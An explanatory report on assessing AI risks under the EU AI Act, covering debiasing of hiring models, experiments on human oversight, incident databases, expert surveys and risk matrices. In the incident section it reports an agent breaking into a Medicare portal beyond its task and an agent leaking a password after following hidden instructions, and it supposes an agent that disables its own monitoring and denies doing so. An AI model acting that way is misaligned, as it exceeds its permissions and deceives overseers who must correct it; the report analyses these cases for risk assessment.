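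This method reduced the gaps in four open models to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1, even in the realistic settings. It also worked when a college was the only hint of race in the CV. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. The method covers only characteristics for which someone has found a direction, and Karvonen and Marks tested only race (Black and white candidates) and gender (men and women). Treating paired CVs equally would also not address indirect discrimination or determine which of the incompatible fairness measures a system should meet for real applicants.

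This method requires access to the model's internals, which deployers that rent a commercial model through an online interface generally lack. Many of them rely on a recruiter to correct biased advice, but experiments are needed to test whether recruiters do so. These deployers can still audit the finished tool with their own job advertisements and instructions, repeat the audit whenever the provider changes the model, and monitor selection rates separately for each position.

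## Experiments with people who oversee AI

The AI Act relies on people to correct the mistakes of all high-risk systems, not just hiring tools. Researchers have tested whether people do this by giving them biased or faulty advice and recording their decisions. Most of the experiments assign the kind of advice at random, so they can show its effect on decisions. They are weaker evidence about ordinary work, where one person may oversee the same system for years.

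### Judging outputs and stopping a system

Under *Article 14* of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The people in charge should be able to:

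- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

Every item on this list except the stop button concerns judging outputs, which is a different task from stopping a system. A recruiter who checks a ranking of applicants needs time, relevant knowledge and permission to disagree, while someone who sees an agent deleting the wrong files needs a control that works at once. A stop button is useless if the warning comes too late. In 2018, a self-driving car alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, according to The Parliament Magazine. Nearly all the experiments below test how well people judge outputs,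 so they provide little evidence about how well people stop systems.

The article requires overseers to be able to do these things but does not specify how many errors they must catch. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), standards for testing compliance were still in development. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) also criticise the Act for lacking rules on how organisations should support oversight and how long it should last.

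### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, report an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. It had three stages:

1. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to pay back.
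2. The team trained models to predict the results from the applicants' characteristics. A "generic" system used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" system left out gender and nationality.
3. That summer, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between two applicants twelve times. They earned more if the applicants they picked had solved more sums or repaid more money.

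Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair system and 477 had advice from the generic one. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The team told the professionals who used it that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals who used the generic system followed it as readily as the others followed the fair system. Without advice, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women, but German professionals who used it still disadvantaged Italians. With the generic system, Italians were less likely to get the job or the loan.

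The team gives two different accounts of how the generic system affected gender bias. Its 2024 paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes a new bias against women. The results chapter of the full report describes a smaller bias against men overall, and a new bias against women among male professionals. In both accounts, the advice moved decisions towards men.

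Two official summaries seem to disagree even more. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) states that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) states that they were just as likely to follow either system. The full report's results are consistent with both statements, because the professionals gave the two systems equally little weight. Even when the advice was strongest, they chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A group that followed the advice in one case out of ten and chose at random in the rest would produce the same figure.

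The 2024 summary adds that the professionals followed their own discriminatory preferences when they ignored the advice. But those preferences affected their choices about as much without AI as with it.

Ignoring the advice also cost them money, as the average results show:

| | No AI | Fair system | Generic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: points repaid by the chosen applicants | 109 | 107 | 110 |
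| Banking: points if the professional had followed all advice | n/a | 115 | 120 |
| Hiring: sums solved by the chosen applicants | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Hiring: sums if the professional had followed all advice | n/a | 61 | 65 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. The systems' advantage may be exaggerated, because the team trained them on data from the same pool of applicants. Real recruiters also know more about a job than these professionals could know about adding up numbers.

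The professionals rated the two systems as equally fair, although the team had told them which one could lead to discrimination. Those who said they relied on the advice were no more likely to follow it. An employer therefore cannot find out whether oversight works by asking the overseers. In follow-up interviews, 13 professionals generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

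### Choosing among equally good CVs

People followed biased advice much more closely in an American experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The 528 participants, recruited online, completed 1,526 usable hiring tasks. In each task, they had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. All the candidates had men's names. The researchers simulated the "AI" recommendations and controlled their bias.

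Anyone who rejected the unsuitable candidate had to leave out one of the four good ones, so every selection had either more white or more non-white candidates. The table gives the estimated share of selections with more white candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Only the white candidates | 90% | 85% |
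| Only the non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The differences between the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The advice had a large effect in both directions, even on participants who thought it was poor. When the bias was more moderate, participants' choices roughly matched it. For high-status jobs, for example, when the advice favoured white candidates 74% of the time, participants did so 75% of the time.

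Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they saw the CVs. This seemed to make them about 13% more likely to go against stereotypes in their choices, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that bias training helps.

The 90% in this experiment and the 55% in the European one measure different things, so they do not show that Americans trust AI more. Wilson and colleagues made the candidates equally good, which left participants little reason to reject the advice, and the simulated AI never recommended the unsuitable candidate, which probably made it look competent. The European professionals compared applicants who differed in income, education and other ways, and they had been warned about the generic system. Together, the experiments suggest that biased advice has the most influence when an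 overseer has no other strong reason to prefer one option. This is common in recruitment near the cut-off, where many candidates are about equally good.

### Doctors and faulty advice

Medical cases usually have a correct diagnosis, so researchers can measure how many errors an overseer misses. This is harder in hiring, where people can disagree about the best candidate. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

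Doctors given correct advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points across all cases, so the loss in the cases with errors may have been nearer 28 points. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training did not prevent the loss, and whether it reduced the loss is unknown because the trial had no untrained group.

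Experience partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Wrong advice can therefore lead experts to misjudge cases they would usually get right. The figures are not estimates of how many cancers are missed in practice, because one wrong suggestion in three or four is probably far more than a hospital would tolerate.

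*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect support made decisions less accurate than they were without AI. Whether AI support helps a doctor overall depends on how often it is wrong and how often the doctor notices.

Adding a doctor to a good model does not always give the best result either. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors a language model and others only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial had 50 doctors, and the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without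 it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this pattern as usual in research on people who work with AI, where the advice often fails to improve human decisions even though people would do better to follow it.

That argument is about average accuracy, but oversight also has other purposes. Two that Corrêa and colleagues name are making someone responsible for the decision and taking a person's circumstances into account. For example, a benefits officer may rightly make an exception that would be scored as wrong on any test.

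### Where oversight worked

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later randomised trial, tested a way to help doctors notice faulty advice. All 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained serious deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how likely the advice was to be right. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

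The traffic light averaged the ratings of three models from different families, so it gave doctors information about each case that did not come from the recommendation. If the models share a mistake, as Kim and colleagues found they often do, the light might be green for a wrong diagnosis. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

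An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, published when the AI Act was still a proposal, gives other examples of successful oversight. Child welfare experts corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice, and drivers took control when their autonomous cars got into danger. The child welfare experts may have known things about the families that the algorithm did not. In these cases, and in the trial with the traffic light, people had some evidence of an error besides the output they were checking.

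Explaining how a system works seems to be less effective. In one reported experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An explanation comes from the system that made the error and may make the error look more convincing.

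### How a reviewer can add errors

Reviewers catch errors, but they also overturn correct decisions. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of which are wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of the wrong decisions but mistakenly overturns 2% of the correct ones.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions that remain | 50 | 30 |
| Correct decisions that the reviewer overturns | 0 | 19 |
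| Total errors | 50 | 49 |

The reviewer changes 39 decisions, correcting 20 and introducing errors in 19, so the review reduces the total number of errors by only one. An employer that reported only the 20 corrections would make the review look far more useful than it is.

Review reduces the total number of errors only if c × e is greater than f × (1 − e), where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. With e at 5% and f at 2%, the reviewer must catch more than 38% of the errors. If a better system made only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, the same reviewer would catch four and add about 20, leaving 26 errors instead of 10. A provider that improves its system therefore has to test the oversight again, because review may now add more errors than it removes.

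The total also gives every error the same weight. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. If the system proposes 1,000 matches, 50 of them false, and two such reviewers work independently, only 18 false matches get past both. But they also wrongly reject about 38 true matches, since one rejection is enough, so the total rises to 56 errors. Requiring both to confirm can still be worthwhile if a false match means that the police stop an innocent person and a missed match only means another check. The benefit shrinks if both reviewers trust the system too much, since they will then miss the same errors.

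These percentages are invented, and a deployer needs to measure its own. It can insert cases with known answers into the reviewers' normal work and count both kinds of mistake. The article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the Act should go further and require randomised trials of oversight for high-risk applications. Such trials would be expensive for a small provider, but even a modest test with known answers would reveal a reviewer who catches almost nothing.

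### When overseers cannot use their judgement

A reviewer who performs well in a test may still be unable to act at work. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists common but mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that automation does not influence human judgement, that operators have the authority to decide, and that people and machines work better together.

Its clearest example of overseers who lack authority comes from Poland, where the public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared questions from their superiors. Understanding the algorithm better would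 not have helped advisers whose managers prohibited overrides.

The EDPS also describes a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. To find out whether they trusted it too much, someone would have to examine the cases in which it was wrong, since the tool may often have been right. Until a deployer has such evidence, it can, as a precaution, follow the EDPS's advice to treat a system as if it made the decisions on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

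### Supervising agents that take many actions

An agent may take hundreds of actions before it produces a result, so its user has to decide which ones to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes it had a silent defect that the checks missed.

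Participants readily noticed the faulty code when a check failed. They often missed the silent defects but were still highly confident. Many had tested the code, but their tests were too general to reveal the fault, and some found evidence of the defect and misread it. The number of clicks or the time spent on a review is therefore poor evidence of oversight. The result fits the medical trials, because a failed check, like a traffic light, shows the overseer where to look. But the sample was small, and the programmers did not have to keep working with the code afterwards.

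Many agents ask the user to approve individual actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user must pursue a goal, grant permissions, check accuracy and foresee consequences all at once. Users who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Reviewing 300 requests at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. The user's review was a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, agents acted under automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of approval requests. In 31, the request was unclear about what would happen. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The reports cover cases that people chose to write about,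 so they cannot show how often approval prevents damage.

People who approve an AI agent's actions automatically may still be watching it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's data on deployed agents, in which experienced users used automatic approval more often but also interrupted agents more often. They seem to have moved from judging each action to watching the whole task and stopping it when necessary. The data do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that need fewer approvals.

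*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners set limits in advance, follow the agent as it works, and review the result afterwards, with more care when the task is important. Setting limits in advance avoids approval fatigue because the user makes one decision instead of hundreds. The study also recommends that tools show whether an action can be undone, and that users be able to rule out a whole approach instead of refusing one action at a time. Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission to delete a folder with one command might ask to delete it with another.

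### Where weak oversight belongs in a taxonomy

A taxonomy can classify weak oversight as a breach of a principle, a source of other risks, or a control that failed. The choice affects how many times an assessor counts the same problem and whom they ask to fix it.

The case for calling it a breach is that people should keep control of AI whether or not anything goes wrong. The Polish advisers who could not override the algorithm lacked that control even when it put a job seeker in the right category. Article 14 partly supports this view, because a provider violates the article by designing a system that nobody can oversee effectively, even if no harm follows. But Corrêa and colleagues note that the Act, unlike the 2019 ethics guidelines, does not name human autonomy as a purpose of oversight. Under Article 14, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or reduce other risks.

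That purpose is the best argument for treating oversight as a control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review, and adds that it can exist unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. It is like a broken smoke alarm, which does not start a fire but leaves a house less safe. On this view, an assessor has to ask what share of errors the overseers catch, which an experiment can measure.

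Uuk and colleagues list limited human oversight as a source of risk, which is defensible under the broad definition of a risk source. But a recruiter who misses a biased recommendation did not create the bias, and if every missing safeguard counts as a source, the category no longer shows where a fault began. The label fits better when overseers add their own errors. Gaudeul and colleagues found that people can introduce bias into AI-supported decisions, and *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* warns that oversight without continuous assessment could make things worse for the people affected.

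In the example of the reviewer with 49 errors, 30 were system errors that the reviewer missed, so they belong under the original risk, with oversight recorded as a failed control. The other 19 are new errors whose source is the reviewer, who overturned correct decisions. Whether there was also a breach depends on whether the reviewer had the time, information and authority to do the job.

For most cases of poor judgement, failed control is therefore the most useful main label. The main exception is a system that nobody can stop. An assessor can test a stop button before any harm occurs, and a button that does not work is a breach even if the system has never made a mistake.

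## Incident records and expert surveys

Experiments show how models and their overseers fail under test conditions. An assessor also has to estimate how likely a failure is in ordinary use and how much harm it would do. These estimates usually draw on records of past incidents and surveys of experts. Researchers have sorted both by the MIT categories, so an assessor can compare the two.

### How databases collect and code incidents

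The AI Incident Database is a public collection of events in which AI reportedly caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors give each new event a number and add later reports about it to the same entry. In a July 2026 copy of the database, software by the researcher Simon Mylius had sorted 988 incidents into the MIT categories.

| Principle | MIT category | Incidents | Share |
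|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Lack of capability or robustness | 253 | 26% |
| Robustness | False or misleading information | 105 | 11% |
| Non-discrimination | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 115 | 12% |
| Privacy | Privacy and security (whole domain) | 76 | 8% |
| Human oversight | Overreliance, and loss of human agency | At most 40 | At most 4% |

The last two rows are upper limits. The privacy and security domain also includes attacks on AI systems, so fewer than 76 incidents may concern personal data. The human oversight figure is the 40 incidents left after subtracting the 948 in the five largest of the seven MIT domains, assuming each incident has one domain. Those 40 cover the two remaining domains, and only one of these contains the two oversight categories.

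Many of the incidents do not involve general-purpose models. The database also covers robotaxis, delivery robots and facial recognition, so the 253 robustness failures are weak evidence of how robust chatbots are.

The coding may contain errors too. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared a language model's classifications with those of two human reviewers on ten incidents. With so few incidents, even if the model had agreed with the reviewers every time, its true error rate could still be about 25%, at the 95% confidence level.

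The OECD's monitor uses AI to summarise news articles and gives a reason for labelling each event an incident (harm occurred) or a hazard (harm could plausibly occur). One of its records, *Agent AI Causes Data Breach by Leaking Sensitive User Information* (2026), describes an agent that followed hidden instructions and leaked a user's one-time password. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) builds a taxonomy from privacy and ethical incidents in another repository, AIAAIC, and looks for the factors that contributed to them at each stage of a system's life. This helps an assessor who wants to know the source of a failure as well as the harm.

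### Why the counts are not rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use. Public databases cannot provide one because their count of failures is incomplete and they have no figure for use. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI-related incident reports had risen 50% year on year. If AI use doubled over the same period, reported incidents per use fell by a quarter.

The number of recorded failures also depends on where editors look. Between May and July 2026 the database gained 148 entries, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. This cluster arose because Atherton, who compiles *AI Incident Roundup*, searched the local press for earlier cases after reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election (Atherton, 2026). Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs in a country or at a company. Some of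 the new entries describe events from 2021 or 2023.

Some harms are also much easier to notice than others. The victim of a wrongful arrest knows about it and may talk to a journalist, whereas someone whose address a chatbot reveals may never find out. If the press reported one in ten wrongful arrests but one in 10,000 leaked addresses, a database with 100 arrests and ten leaks would represent 1,000 arrests and 100,000 leaks.

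Trends in the shares can also mislead. According to MIT's incident timeline, the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share due to fraud and scams rose every year. AI systems have not necessarily become more reliable, because a surge in one category lowers the share of all the others. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of the reported incidents. If robustness failures rose from 40 of 100 incidents to 60 of 300, their share would halve even though their number had grown by half.

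### Classifying cases by source and principle

A single well-documented incident proves that a kind of failure can happen outside a test, and its details show where the failure began.

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal run without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. It notified the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

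The agent breached the principle of human oversight because nobody stopped it, and the breach apparently went unnoticed for weeks. It also breached robustness because it responded wrongly when conditions changed. When the first institute's data proved inaccessible, it should have reported this to the user. Whether it breached privacy is less clear. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information, and the prime minister said much the same in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Non-public files need not contain personal data, so on this evidence the case was a near miss for privacy.

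The breach had several sources. In the Code of Practice's terms, the agent had the capability to find a weakness, a propensity to keep looking for a way in, and the affordance of access to outside systems. The weakness in the portal also contributed.

The case is hard to classify in the MIT scheme. The database counts a system as deployed once end users have it, so an agent that only its developer uses would be "pre-deployment". That label applies to 22 of the 988 incidents. The breach became public only in late September, so the July counts cannot include it.

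An agent could also interfere with oversight. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a server, and the agent takes this routine instruction as permission to switch off its own monitoring software. When an employee later asks about the change, the agent denies making it.

This would breach human oversight, because people could no longer see the agent's errors and correct them. Overseers in most of the experiments failed to notice errors, whereas this agent would remove their means of noticing them. The case would also involve robustness, because the agent misread an ordinary instruction and gave a false account of its actions. The likely sources would be training, which shaped how the agent interprets instructions, and the access rights that let it change the monitoring.

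Another case from 2026, listed in the AI Incident Database, is an allegation that an AI-assisted layoff process at Meta in May discriminated against employees on protected leave by selecting them disproportionately. If this is true, people lost their jobs partly because they had used a legal right. The source of the risk would depend on how the process worked. For example, a system that ranked employees by recent output would disadvantage people on leave without using leave as a criterion, much as a hiring model can disadvantage women by marking down career breaks. If managers approved the selection without checking it, human oversight failed too.

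| Case | Likely source | Principles breached |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Training; use without the usual safeguards | Human oversight, robustness |
| Disabled monitoring (hypothetical) | Training; access rights | Human oversight, robustness |
| Layoffs (alleged) | Not established | Non-discrimination, possibly human oversight |

Both agent cases would fit the MIT category for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, which is separate from the two oversight categories. A database that gives each event only one category would therefore not count either case under human oversight, although both were clear failures of it.

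### What 272 experts estimated

Expert surveys can cover harms that have not happened yet or that nobody reports. The largest recent one, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method with 272 specialists from 37 countries. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the others, and sharing reasons can clear up misunderstandings. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

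The experts rated 24 risks, using the MIT categories, but estimated severity only for those in which they claimed expertise. Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in lack of robustness, 127 in loss of human agency, 106 in privacy and 100 in unfair discrimination. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments add no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures.

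The scale covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear here in shortened form:

| Level | Physical harm | Privacy | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | At most minor injuries | At most a contained breach of basic data | At most noticeable bias |
| 2, minor | Injuries but no deaths | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Breach affecting up to a million people | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
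| 4, severe | Up to a million deaths | Breach affecting more than a million people, or widespread surveillance | Systemic oppression |
| 5, catastrophic | More than a million deaths | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Systemic oppression worldwide |

A risk's severity score is the average level, weighted by these probabilities. For example, one expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm and a 30% chance of severe harm, for a score of 3.3.

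For a scenario without further measures, the experts gave the highest scores to dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks (3.49 each), followed by concentration of power (3.47) and false information (3.44). False information, a failure of robustness, is the only one of these five that falls under the four principles. Loss of privacy, unfair discrimination, lack of robustness and loss of human agency rank lower, and overreliance on AI, the other oversight category, ranks 20th.

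The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, assuming pragmatic measures are in place. Only five risks exceeded 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. The estimates for privacy, discrimination, robustness and human agency therefore lie between 5% and 10%. They are probably higher without further measures, since 18 of the 24 risks then reach 10%.

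The order of the risks is less certain than a ranking suggests, because the top five scores lie within 0.05 points of each other. The average also hides important differences, since a risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, the same as one that is equally likely to cause negligible or catastrophic harm. It treats all steps on the scale as equal, although moving from level 3 to level 4 can mean going from 99 deaths to several hundred thousand.

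The probabilities need even more caution. The survey's format may have raised the striking estimate of a 5% chance that AI discrimination leads to systemic oppression worldwide, or to some equally grave outcome, within five years. Experts had to divide 100 points among five boxes, and they may have been reluctant to leave the box for catastrophe empty. If an expert put five points there as a precaution, the survey would count that as a 5% estimate.

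Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several other biases. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a proven record as forecasters, some had nominated themselves, and each rated the risks they worked on. Earlier research found that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. However, the panel's estimates were within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. The team also warns against combining the figures. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but many events would count under several risks.

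*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures against four systemic risks, including harmful bias and discrimination. The experts most favoured incident reporting and the sharing of security information, which 70% to 91% of them, depending on the risk, agreed would be effective. Only about six of the 76 worked in industry, and the survey assumed that companies would carry out each measure well. The result is now two years old and measures opinion rather than effects, but the favoured measure would also improve the incident records.

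### Where the records and the experts disagree

The incident database and the experts agree most closely on false information, which accounts for 105 incidents and which the experts rank fifth for severity. They differ on other robustness failures, which are the largest category in the database but fall outside the experts' top five. Both results can be right, because a system may make many errors that each do limited harm.

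Incident records and expert surveys differ most on weapons and cyberattacks. This risk ties for the highest severity score, and more experts (26.8%) named it among their three greatest concerns than any other risk. Yet only about six of the 988 incidents involve it, a figure obtained by subtraction. A small number of past cases is weak evidence against the risk of a rare disaster. If such an attack had a 2% chance of happening each year, ten years would pass without one about 82% of the time. Attackers also hide what they do, and experts who spend their careers on a danger may overestimate it. The records alone cannot show which of these explanations matters most.

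Some of the risks that worry experts can hardly appear in an incident database. Concentration of power, for example, happens gradually, with no single date or victim, so there may never be an event to record.

The two sources seem to agree on human oversight, with at most 40 incidents in the database and 20th place for overreliance in the Delphi study, but both probably understate the risk. If a recruiter fails to correct a biased recommendation, a database that allows one category per event will usually record discrimination. None of the Delphi study's ten areas of harm was a loss of control over decisions, so experts had to express that concern through another area, such as civil rights or physical harm. When they could name their three greatest concerns, overreliance rose from 20th place to eighth.

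Victims of privacy violations and discrimination often cannot see the harm, so the incident counts for these risks are almost certainly too low. The experts' catastrophe estimates for the same risks may well be too high, for the reasons that Saeri and colleagues give. Averaging the two sources would not cancel out the errors, because one counts past events and the other estimates the chance of an extreme outcome.

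An assessor can use the incident records to find failures that have already happened and the survey to find severe ones that have not. Neither gives the likelihood of harm for a particular product. The Delphi estimates concern all AI systems worldwide, so a company that copied a 10% estimate into its own assessment would attribute the worldwide risk to one chatbot. The provider's or deployer's logs are a better source for the likelihood of everyday failures, because they record how often people used the system as well as some of its errors.

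## How a risk assessment uses the categories

Incident records and expert surveys describe AI in general, so an organisation that wants to use a particular system has to assess its risks itself. ISO 31000, the standard that supplied the terms source, event, consequence and control, also sets out the steps. The EDPS explains them in its November 2025 guidance, which it wrote for staff of EU institutions who develop, buy or run AI systems:

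1. **Identification**: the organisation lists its risks in a register, with their sources and the events that could cause harm.
2. **Analysis**: it estimates how likely each risk is and how severe the consequences would be.
3. **Evaluation**: it compares the result with criteria it has set and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
4. **Treatment**: it chooses and carries out measures, checks what risk remains, and repeats the step if that is still too much.

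A taxonomy helps most with identifying risks. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) treats taxonomies as tools for that step and deals with likelihood and severity separately. The categories are also of some use later, and sorting by source helps with different things than sorting by principle.

| Step | Sorting by source | Sorting by principle |
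|---|---|---|
| Identification | Prompts the assessor to look at data, training, release and use | Prompts the assessor to ask about each right |
| Analysis | Indicates where the evidence is, such as the provider's tests or the deployer's logs | Indicates what to measure, such as leaks or a gap between groups |
| Evaluation | Little help | Indicates which laws set a minimum |
| Treatment | Indicates who can repair the fault | Indicates what to measure again afterwards |

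No taxonomy supplies a probability or says how much risk is acceptable.

### What the EDPS lists and what it leaves open

The EDPS sorts risks by data protection principle. Its overview lists 15 risks: five concern fairness, three accuracy, three security, two people's rights over their data, one data minimisation, and one systems that nobody can explain, a problem the EDPS treats as an obstacle to complying with everything else. For each risk, it names the stages of a system's life at which the problem can arise and suggests technical measures. Because the EDPS defines the risk event as non-compliance, each heading is in effect a rule that the institution might break.

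One fault can violate several principles. The EDPS puts overfitting, in which a model learns its training data too closely, under fairness. It also says an overfitted model effectively memorises that data, and it lists the disclosure of training data as a risk under security. An assessor who looked only under fairness would find the overfitting but miss the risk of disclosure.

The guidance covers only identifying and treating risks. The EDPS declines to rank the likelihood or severity of the 15 risks because both depend too much on the setting, and it leaves analysis and evaluation to each institution. This is sensible, since a false statement about a person does far more damage in a police file than in a draft invitation, but it leaves institutions without ready-made answers for the hardest part of the work.

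The EDPS gives institutions that buy a system a list of information to request from the provider, including how it collected its data, how it tested the model and how the results differ between groups. It recommends that false positive rates, false negative rates and calibration be similar across groups, but these three conditions cannot all hold when the groups' base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. A buyer should decide which of them matters most before writing the call for tenders.

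### A matrix in which severity dominates

For the analysis step, the EDPS uses a matrix from a report that Isabel Barberá wrote for the EDPB's expert programme. It rates each combination of severity and likelihood as follows:

| Severity | If unlikely | If likelihood is low | If likelihood is high | If likelihood is very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very limited | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Limited | Low | Medium | High | High |
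| Significant | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Very significant | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |

The EDPS also writes that risk is likelihood multiplied by impact, but the matrix does not follow that formula if likelihood and impact are each scored from 1 to 4, as is usual. An unlikely event with very significant consequences and a very likely event with very limited ones both score 4, but the first is a very high risk in the matrix and the second is a medium one.

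Unequal numbers can reconcile the two. If the four levels of likelihood count as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and those of severity as 1, 4, 9 and 40, every product up to 4 is low, 8 and 9 are medium, 16 to 32 are high, and 36 or more is very high. Other numbers would also work, but these make the value judgement visible, since a very significant harm counts 40 times as much as a very limited one.

A harm of very significant severity is rated very high risk at every likelihood. This stops an institution from dismissing a disaster as improbable. It also hides progress, because a safeguard that cut the probability of such a harm from one in ten to one in a million would not change the rating. An assessor should therefore record the estimated likelihood next to the rating.

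### Scoring a CV-screening assistant

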